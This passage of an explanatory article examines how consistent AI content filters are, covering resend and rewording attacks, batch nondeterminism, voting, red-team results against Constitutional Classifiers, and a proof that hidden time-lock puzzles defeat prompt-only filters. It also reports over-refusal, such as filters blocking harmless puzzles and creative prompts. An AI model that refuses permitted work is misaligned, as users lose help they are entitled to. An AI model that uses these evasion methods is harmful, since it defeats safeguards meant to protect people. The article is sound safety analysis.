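Any edit, however, changes the hash and produces a new draw. In the two-filter example, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five slightly different versions of a request gets through, the same as for five resends under the random choice. If all requests share stored draws instead, a trivial edit usually changes little, because the same draws apply to nearly identical text. Hashing makes the filter deterministic only for exact resends, and in the story logs that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, edits after a refusal were far more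 common than resends.

The provider could ignore capitalization and spacing when computing the hash, which would stop the most trivial edits from producing a new draw. To stop rewordings as well, it would have to give the same draw to every text with the same meaning. That requires another classifier to decide which texts mean the same thing, and people could search for that classifier's boundary too.

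## Can a filter be made to return the same decision every time?

Engineers can make a filter deterministic by writing fixed rules or by removing the randomness from a neural network. Fixed rules always return the same decision for the same input, but they make many mistakes. Neural filters are usually more accurate, but making their decisions repeatable while they serve many users at once takes special software, which slows them down.

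### Fixed rules and their errors

Word lists block too much and miss too much. A list that contains "kill" rejects a question about how to kill a frozen computer program but passes a threat that uses none of the listed words.

A single pattern can match many different strings. A pattern for 16 digits in groups of four catches credit card numbers, but it also catches some order numbers and misses card numbers spelled out in words. Checking the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others, can remove some of the false alarms, since about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers fail this check.

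Matching against known files compares hashes, the short digital fingerprints that Anthropic computes for uploaded images. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a match almost certainly means an exact copy. Perceptual hashes summarise how a picture looks, so they can recognise a resized copy. But someone has to decide how close a match must be, and that threshold brings back both false matches and missed ones. Neither kind of hash can recognise harmful material that isn't in the database.

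An audit of AutoMod, the tool that screens chat on the streaming site Twitch, suggests how large these errors can be. AutoMod seems to rely heavily on swear words, though it isn't purely a word list. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that it caught only 22% of hateful messages, and 19% of those that every human annotator in one dataset had called hateful. Of the messages it missed, 89.8% contained no profanity. In another dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless messages it blocked contained profanity. Changing the order of the messages never changed a decision, so AutoMod apparently judged each one alone. This makes its decisions more repeatable, because earlier messages can't alter the outcome, but the filter also can't tell a friendly joke from the latest in a series of insults.

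A word list also covers only the subjects its makers thought to include. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters that developers use to clean training text, one of them a word list, with three guard models. The filters missed much of what the guard models flagged on privacy, intellectual property and politics. The study also cites earlier work showing that such lists remove harmless writing by sex educators and gay and transgender people, along with innocent mentions of body parts. The filters were not meant to police a chatbot, and the guard models also make mistakes, so the comparison is better evidence of gaps in subject matter than of error rates.

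### China's keyword library and refusal tests

China has written fixed rules into a national standard for generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to screen what users type. An appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Each of eight risks to politics and public order, such as inciting separatism, needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums total 2,500, so providers have a good deal of freedom over the rest.

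The same appendix describes two refusal tests. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, subjects on which a crude keyword filter would probably block too much. Testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

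These tests measure coverage and over-blocking but not repeatability, because testers don't have to ask any question twice. A model that refuses each question in the first set 95% of the time would score about the same as one that always refuses 95% of the questions and always answers the rest, but resending a refused question could get an answer only from the first model.

The standard is also recommended, not mandatory, according to a guide to Chinese AI rules by Tech Jacks Solutions, and the appendix with the keyword and refusal figures is labelled "for reference". The main text has a general rule without percentages, which requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. Providers may still have a reason to follow the standard because it supports the registration of AI services. The editors of the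 English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable.

### Where the chance in a neural filter comes from

The obvious source of inconsistent decisions is sampling, in which a language model picks each token by a random draw from the candidates it has scored. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random draw.

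A fixed random seed can also make the choice repeatable, without giving up variety. SGLang, a free program for running language models, adds noise to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang computes the noise from the seed, so the same input and seed always produce the same choice. A provider that used this for refusals would have to set the seed itself, because a user who could change the seed would get a new random choice on each attempt.

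Yet answers vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

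The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for every token.

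Rounding alone wouldn't cause variation if the numbers were always added in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a language model produces text, this order normally doesn't depend on which of the graphics chip's parallel processors finishes first, although many engineers had assumed it did. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

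Other people's requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes many requests in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest way to divide up the work for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, each processor adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the results, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, the chip has enough work to give each processor whole requests, so one processor adds all four numbers from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. After rounding, the two sums can differ slightly. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the difference looks random to a user.

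A tiny difference changes the output only when two candidates for the next token have almost the same score. The answers can then diverge quickly, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost nothing in common.

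In models that reason before they answer, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. For a classifier that returns a single score, rounding can change the decision only if the score is extremely close to the threshold.

### Keeping the additions in order

*Batch-invariant computation* makes the chip add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM, another widely used program for running models, now offers a batch-invariant mode, and SGLang has a similar one.

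The deterministic mode is slower because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. The table compares the two modes in four tests, which used different models and hardware.

| Measured by | Test | Ordinary mode | Batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| LMSYS | Average time over several workloads | baseline | 34% longer |
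| Gond and colleagues | Output for 11 simultaneous requests | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but it slowed all the others in its batch. They suggest this slowdown may be why companies use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and checking. LMSYS recommends its own mode mainly for those purposes.

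Newer methods reduce the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. Because the batch size never changes, the fast ordinary methods nearly always add numbers in the same order, and the generation step in the table takes 32.6 milliseconds instead of 88.4. The system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant computation in tests that included DeepSeek-V3, a very large model.

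Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed and then recheck it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match the recheck, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the system does the extra work only for requests that require repeatable output.

These slowdowns apply to chatbots that write whole answers. An input classifier that returns a score reads the text once and writes almost nothing, so a provider could make it deterministic without slowing down the main model. The whole system still wouldn't be repeatable, because the main model could refuse on one run and answer on the next, and an output classifier would get a different answer to judge each time.

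How well the deterministic modes work depends on the model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' raw scores bit for bit. They varied the batch, how the server split long prompts and whether it reused stored work from earlier requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons, as did SGLang's in one of two configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of both programs produced mismatches in every kind of test. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches matched.

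A mismatch in the last digit of a score rarely changes a word, so these failures don't mean that a third of the answers would differ. They may also reflect which models the developers have checked. vLLM's manual page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which the developers have tested it, which include Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3.

Qin and colleagues then built their own system and used computer-checked proofs to show that batching and stored work can't change its output. The proofs assume that the chip and the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, work as intended. The system's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. So far it runs on only one graphics chip, while the largest models need many, and it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

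### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how much this affects refusals. It combines four studies, all at temperature zero and mostly with small models.

The first study sent the same prompts to three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, in batches of 1 to 32, and collected 31,410 scored responses. An automatic scorer reported a changed decision for 0.51% of safety prompts and a changed result for 0.14% of ordinary test questions. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or one in 600.

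The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model, and safety decisions were no more likely to change than ordinary answers. A model's rate correlated with how often its text changed at all (0.91), but the type of safety training it had received didn't predict the rate. Of the changes, 159 went from answering to refusing and 81 went from refusing to answering. Kadadekar didn't correct these figures by hand, but if the scorer was wrong as often as in the first study, the highest true rate would be about 0.65%.

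In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the result for a given request, and found no overall effect in 14,250 records. The test could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and in most cases Kadadekar couldn't confirm that the requests had run together. Of the 31 changes that did occur, 28 were in the dangerous direction, from refusing to answering.

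The fourth study tested directly whether batching causes the variation. Kadadekar took 55 cases from the first study in which the automatic scorer had reported a change and reran each on the same type of chip, using vLLM in both its ordinary and batch-invariant modes. In ordinary mode, the decision changed in 22 cases and the text in 25. In batch-invariant mode, neither changed in any case. The scorer may have mislabelled some of the 22, but the comparison of texts doesn't depend on a scorer. For these models on this system, batching therefore explains the variation at temperature zero.

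These rates are far below those in *The Instability of Safety*, where an average of 7.8% of requests got more than one label at temperature zero. Much of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Larsen ran each request five times and counted it if any run differed, while Kadadekar compared one condition with another. If each run has a 1% chance of differing from the usual result, two runs disagree about 2% of the time, but five runs include a disagreement about 4.9% of the time, so Larsen's method gives a rate about 2.5 times as high for the same amount of variation.

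Larsen also used three labels, and counting partial answers as refusals cut the rate across all temperatures by a factor of 2.2. Dividing 7.8% by both factors gives about 1.4%, within the range Kadadekar found across 15 models. This adjustment is rough, since the factor of 2.2 may be different at temperature zero.

The remaining gap to 0.16% has several possible causes. Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at a temperature of 1, so it could label the same reply differently on different runs. Kadadekar reviewed labels by hand, but nobody did so for Larsen's study. Larsen also used larger models and included many requests for copyrighted material, on which decisions were especially unstable. Both studies used vLLM's ordinary mode, so Larsen's results don't suggest that batch-invariant computation would fail on those models, but nobody appears to have repeated Larsen's experiment with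 it switched on.

### Voting

A company that rents a filter can't change how the chips add numbers. It can call the filter several times and combine the answers, and for high-stakes decisions Larsen recommends voting.

Suppose a harmful request passes the filter 20% of the time, and the company makes five independent calls and follows the majority. The request then passes only if at least three calls pass it:

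10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

A stricter rule blocks the request if any of the five calls flags it. All five calls pass it 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 attempts. But the rule also often blocks harmless requests that the filter flags only occasionally. If each call flags such a request 20% of the time, the rule blocks it 1 − 0.8⁵ of the time, or 67%.

| Rule | Harmful request passes | Harmful request passes within ten tries | Harmless request blocked |
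|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 45% | 5.8% |
| Block on any flag | 0.03% | 0.3% | 67% |

Majority voting reduces both errors here, but someone who resends the harmful request ten times still has an almost even chance of getting it through at least once. With 11 calls, each attempt passes about 1.2% of the time, and with 21 calls about 0.1%, though the company pays for 21 calls on every request. If the filter passes a request exactly half the time, a majority vote will too, however many calls it uses.

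Blocking a request on any flag almost removes the benefit of resending a harmful one, but it gives honest users a new reason to resend theirs. The harmless request in the table is blocked two times in three, so it takes three tries on average to pass.

Voting also requires calls that vary independently. A deterministic filter gives the same answer to all five calls, and a filter that keeps one decision for a while, as Moonshot's seems to have done, may do the same. Five calls made at the same moment could therefore be little better than one. Fresh votes never make a filter fully deterministic, unlike the fixed draws that Ahmadi and colleagues studied.

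### What breaks repeatability

A filter can return the same decision every time as long as the system and the input stay the same. Besides stopping resends, this lets a provider that receives a complaint run the request again and get the decision the user got. Qin and colleagues point out that without this repeatability, an operator can't reproduce a request without also reproducing the traffic and stored work that surrounded it.

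Real services change often, and a new model version, threshold or keyword can reverse a decision. So can changes unrelated to policy. Qin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to a different type of chip, compiler version or number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or generation of graphics chips can change a model's answers. A provider that uses several kinds of chip would therefore have to send identical requests to identical machines, or accept that the decision sometimes depends on the machine.

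A provider could freeze every part of its filter, but then it couldn't fix mistakes. Under the Chinese standard's weekly updates, for example, a provider could at most promise that the same request gets the same decision until the next update. It could still reproduce old decisions if it recorded which version made each one and kept those versions and the hardware to run them.

A filter's input can change even when the user repeats the same message. Some filters also use earlier messages and account history, and the chatbot's hidden instructions may contain the date, which would change the input every day. A provider can avoid this by having the filter check each message alone, as AutoMod apparently does, but the filter then misses harm that is only apparent from context.

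Users can also change the input, and an added comma may be enough to change a classifier's decision. Word lists are less sensitive to such edits, because they block a request as long as it contains a listed word. Once the user removes that word, the request passes every time.

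## Can a learned filter be predictable and still catch what it should?

Word lists make too many mistakes to use alone, so providers rely mainly on learned filters, meaning classifiers and refusals trained on examples. Nobody can look up a learned filter's decisions in a list. Users can still learn what to expect if the filter is nearly always right, but its error rate must be very low because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

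### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with 95% coverage blocks 950 of the harmful ones. If it also blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, that adds 4,995 blocks. Of the 5,945 blocked requests, 84% are harmless, even though the filter decides correctly on 99.5% of all requests.

If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the coverage and f the over-blocking rate, then

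share of blocks that are mistakes = (1 − h)f ÷ [(1 − h)f + hc]

Over-blocking would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.095% for even half of the blocks in this example to be correct. The provider could reduce it that far by raising the threshold, but the filter would then miss more of what it should catch. The table adds two invented thresholds to the example.

| Threshold | Coverage | Over-blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
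|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.05% | 200 | 500 | 38% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 150 more harmful requests, but blocks about 30 more harmless requests for each one stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops only 40 more, and blocks over 1,100 more harmless requests for each. A provider might accept that many mistaken blocks when filtering requests for help with nerve agents, but not when filtering requests for song lyrics.

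If all blocked users are equally likely to retry, about five in six of those who retry at the middle threshold have a harmless request.

The same filter's blocks are correct much more often where harmful requests are common. If 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, it blocks 95 of them and four or five harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 20 is a mistake. Some providers therefore use a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious requests, then use a more accurate one to decide which of those to block.

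### What current classifiers achieve

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and the researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples.

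The first version had very strict thresholds. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a usable product.

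For the next version, the researchers narrowed the rules to chemical weapons and greatly expanded the list of harmless content. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest coverage that stayed within set limits on over-blocking. One limit was that over-blocking could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. The resulting system blocked 95% of a set of automated attempts to get past it, compared with 14% when the model had only its trained refusals.

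This version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Under the broader rules on all four kinds of weapon, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude already computes those numbers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. It judges each answer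 together with the request, since some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

The researchers compared this system with three earlier designs by paying people to attack each one. They counted a gap as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk gaps found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
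|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be due to the new techniques. Two of the intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

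The clearest improvement is in cost. The evidence on coverage is encouraging but thin. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 gaps on average, but would still have a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocks per million requests. That count includes correct blocks, so the filter blocks at most 500 harmless requests, about a tenth as many as in the example. However, this filter covers only one field. Ten such filters for ten fields would together block 0.5% of all traffic if their blocks never overlapped.

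### Comparing guard models

Companies that don't build their own classifiers can choose from many guard models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares some of them on 7,232 prompts from three public collections. The testing firm partnered with Nvidia, whose guard models are in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently.

The headline measure is the F1 score, which combines coverage with precision, the share of blocks that are correct:

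F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

A filter's precision, and therefore its F1 score, depends on how common harmful requests are. In the million-request example, precision is 16% and F1 is only 0.27. A filter with the same coverage and over-blocking would score 0.97 on XSTest, one of the three collections, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. A filter can therefore score high on a test like this even if most of its blocks in real use are mistakes.

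Artificial Analysis therefore also reports coverage separately from the share of safe prompts allowed. Some guard models catch more but block more by mistake, and others do the reverse, so the firm concludes that no single model is best. It suggests permissive filters for consumer chat and creative tools, where a few misses are tolerable, and restrictive ones for uses like medical tools and child safety.

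Each guard model ran at temperature zero. The scores measure accuracy and speed, but not whether a model makes the same decision when given the same input again, or how much it adds to a complete system. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that one guard model's share of a system's refusals ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the test set-up, with the rest coming from the main model.

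### Consistent and wrong

A filter can treat similar requests alike and still be wrong about nearly all of them. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested whether AI models could find and solve logic puzzles hidden in invented documents, such as receipts, letters and logbook notes. The puzzles were harmless, but content filters blocked 585 of the 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed for technical reasons. In the other 14, the model recovered nearly all of the hidden facts.

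Anyone running these puzzles would soon have learned to expect a block, but they could hardly have foreseen it from a policy on harmful content. The filter was therefore consistent but not predictable in the sense used here.

Its decisions also varied greatly from model to model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 versions that set out the puzzle in formal notation, but only 56 of the 480 written as prose, or about 12%. Perhaps the notation resembled something in the filter's training data, but Eisner couldn't inspect the filters to check.

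In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) report both consistent and inconsistent refusals from tests of AI tools for designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 blocked four of their creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and blocked them again on several further attempts. Two of the four were requests for puzzles and one was for a set of game rules. Other models answered some prompts they had refused once the researchers repeated them, and answered others only after the researchers added that the content was fictional.

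Honest users can live with an inconsistent mistake more easily than a consistent one. If a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request on 80% of runs, the user gets through after five tries on average. If the provider then makes the filter deterministic by taking a majority vote over many stored draws, the same request will almost certainly never pass. The filter's errors become permanent for that wording, and at the middle threshold in the example, most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. Providers therefore have more reason to reduce over-blocking before they make a filter deterministic than after.

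### Equal treatment for paraphrases

One proposed remedy is to train a filter to give the same score to texts that mean the same. As Pinneri and Louizos showed with guard models, this can greatly reduce the number of decisions that change with the wording. Their method first scores n paraphrases of an answer, giving p₁ to pₙ, and derives a single target p̂ from these scores. Training then reduces the average distance from the target:

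loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) ÷ n

This formula doesn't account for whether the answer is actually safe. Suppose a harmful answer has five paraphrases, and the guard model gives them safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches only the last. The mean of the five scores is 0.66 and the median is 0.8, so training towards either would make the guard model consistent by teaching it to pass all five, including the one it had correctly caught.

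The researchers' more cautious target is meant to reduce this danger, but it can also spread a mistaken block to every paraphrase of a harmless text. To get the shared decision right, a developer still needs people or a better model to label examples.

### Rules that the filter reads

Users have to guess what a filter has learned from its training examples. Some newer classifiers instead take a written policy as input along with each text and check whether the text violates it. The Artificial Analysis comparison of guard models includes several of these, among them OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

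Willner (2026) argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that with a classifier that reads the policy, a company can change what it moderates just by editing a document. Normally, when a company changes its policy on hate speech, for example, it has to have people relabel examples and then retrain its classifier, which can take months.

Willner took about an hour to build a demonstration filter for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. It worked well on real examples from the social network X, but Willner had not tested it on a second set and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops such classifiers, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

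A filter that reads written rules helps predictability mainly because the provider can publish the same text that the filter applies. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also begin with written rules, but those rules only shape the training examples, and the finished classifier doesn't read them. A filter that reads the rules still has to interpret them. Willner notes that many models tend to follow their own safety training instead of the policy they are given, and that Zentropi had to develop special training methods to prevent this.

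The policy also has to be clear. Willner expects the approach to work where people can agree reasonably well on what a rule means, and to work poorly for rules as subjective as "this feels creepy". A ban on undressing real people in photographs is easy to apply to most requests, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a joke breaks a ban on "harmful stereotypes". Users can learn from a published rule like that which subjects are risky, but not which requests will fail.

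Asking the model for its rules is a poor substitute, since Mittal's audit found that models' behavior often contradicts their stated rules. Mittal also classified the stated rules as absolute refusal, refusal with exceptions, or dependent on how a request is framed. The type of rule was the same for all four models in only five of 45 categories (11%), so a user who has learned what one chatbot refuses can't infer much about what another will refuse.

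The audit has weaknesses that affect these figures. Its questions pushed for definite commitments, which may have led models to claim firmer rules than they otherwise would. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, also sorted the rules into types. When Mittal had GPT-4o sort them again, it disagreed with DeepSeek on 24 of 180 rules, 18 of them from o4-mini. Penalising o4-mini for the categories in which it gave no clear policy lowers its score from 80% to 57%, only slightly above GPT-4.1's.

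### Judging the answer instead of the request

When a model decides whether to refuse based on what a user seems to intend, rewording a request can change the decision by making the intent look different. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse suspicious requests. The model fully answered one technical question about fireworks but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in different words.

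OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, using a method it calls *safe completion*. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving only general information, and refusing while suggesting alternatives. During training, one scoring model rates how safe each answer is and another rates how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks for dangerous details. A full answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the subject in general terms but leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, which gives the highest reward, 0.6. A refusal that offers helpful alternatives can also earn more than a curt one, because the alternatives count towards helpfulness.

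OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The older policy required the model to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. For instance, the model can now answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, collecting four answers to each from every model. They compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and did about as well as the other version on harmless and openly malicious ones. Across their experiments, they also found that safe completion made the remaining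 mistakes less severe and the safe answers more helpful. The results were similar when they compared GPT-5 with o3, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

These are OpenAI's tests of its own method, and they measure safety and helpfulness, not consistency. In principle, judging the answer should make wording matter less, because two phrasings of one question ask for the same information. Wording would still matter, though, because under the policy the model must refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. And where a refusal-trained model alternates between answering and refusing, a safe-completion model might vary in how much detail it gives, which a count of refusals would miss.

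*Safe completion* replaces some refusals with partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead proposes to leave the decision to refuse unchanged, but adjust the model's internal activity so that the refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives. That could make the refusal easier to accept.

### Do partial answers satisfy people?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They showed 480 participants in the United States a series of chatbot requests with prewritten replies, and asked them to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each request. Some replies were bare refusals, some gave a reason or offered something related, and some answered in full. Others, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information without usable details and never mentioned refusing.

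Participants liked full answers best, whatever their supposed motive. Partial compliance came next, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. The motive made almost no difference to ratings, but whether the reply matched participants' expectations mattered a great deal.

The study measured opinions of a single reply, so it can't show whether partial answers reduce retries. The rule that another try is worthwhile when pV > c suggests that they should, at least for honest users. If a full answer would save someone 20 minutes, a ten-second resend is worthwhile when the pass probability is above 0.8%. If a partial answer has already saved 15 of those minutes, a resend can save only five more, so the threshold rises to 3.3%. Someone who needs exactly the omitted details gains nothing from the partial answer and has as much reason to try again as before.

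Partial compliance makes a filter less open. The researchers designed these replies to be vague while appearing cooperative, so a user may not realise that the system has withheld anything. A user who mistakes a filtered answer for the model's best has no reason to retry, but also can't learn the rules or complain about a mistake. OpenAI's published example of a safe completion avoids this by stating what the model won't provide before offering general help.

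Models still seem to rarely give partial answers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. However, Li and colleagues counted a response as partial only if it delivered part of what the user had asked for, so many safe completions would count as refusals because they offer related help instead.

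### What no outside filter can guarantee

Better training may continue to reduce both kinds of error, but there are limits to what a filter outside the model can guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used ideas from cryptography to prove several such limits in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads only the prompt, runs much faster than the model and cannot access the model's internal workings when deciding.

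The theorem applies to any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for that model such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter would block both at practically the same rate, so if it blocked 0.5% of the innocent prompts, it would catch only about 0.5% of these harmful ones. This holds whether the filter is deterministic or stochastic.

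The proof assumes that there are *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. Ball and colleagues use a puzzle in which the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If r = 2, t = 5 and n = 33, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4.

The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 2⁵, or 32. Knowing the prime factors lets the maker replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 12, and 2¹² = 4,096 leaves the same remainder as 2³² when divided by 33, which is 4. The shortcut saves nothing with five squarings, but it saves nearly all the work with billions. Cryptographers know of no quick method for anyone who can't factor n, even with many computers working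 in parallel.

In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key needed to read a harmful request hidden in the prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't, and without the key it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem shows that some language models can't be made safe by filtering, but a reader could object that ordinary chatbots don't look for hidden puzzles in their prompts and obey what they find. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million from a project on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The result is most worrying for someone who has to filter a model they don't trust, and much less relevant to a company that filters its own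 model and has trained it not to behave this way.

The theorem doesn't prevent a filter from catching 95% of the harmful requests people send, since few of them involve cryptography. It doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model itself, though Ball and colleagues object that a provider could use such a filter in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter safe. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads Claude's internal numbers as the model runs, so it could in principle detect what the model has extracted from a prompt.

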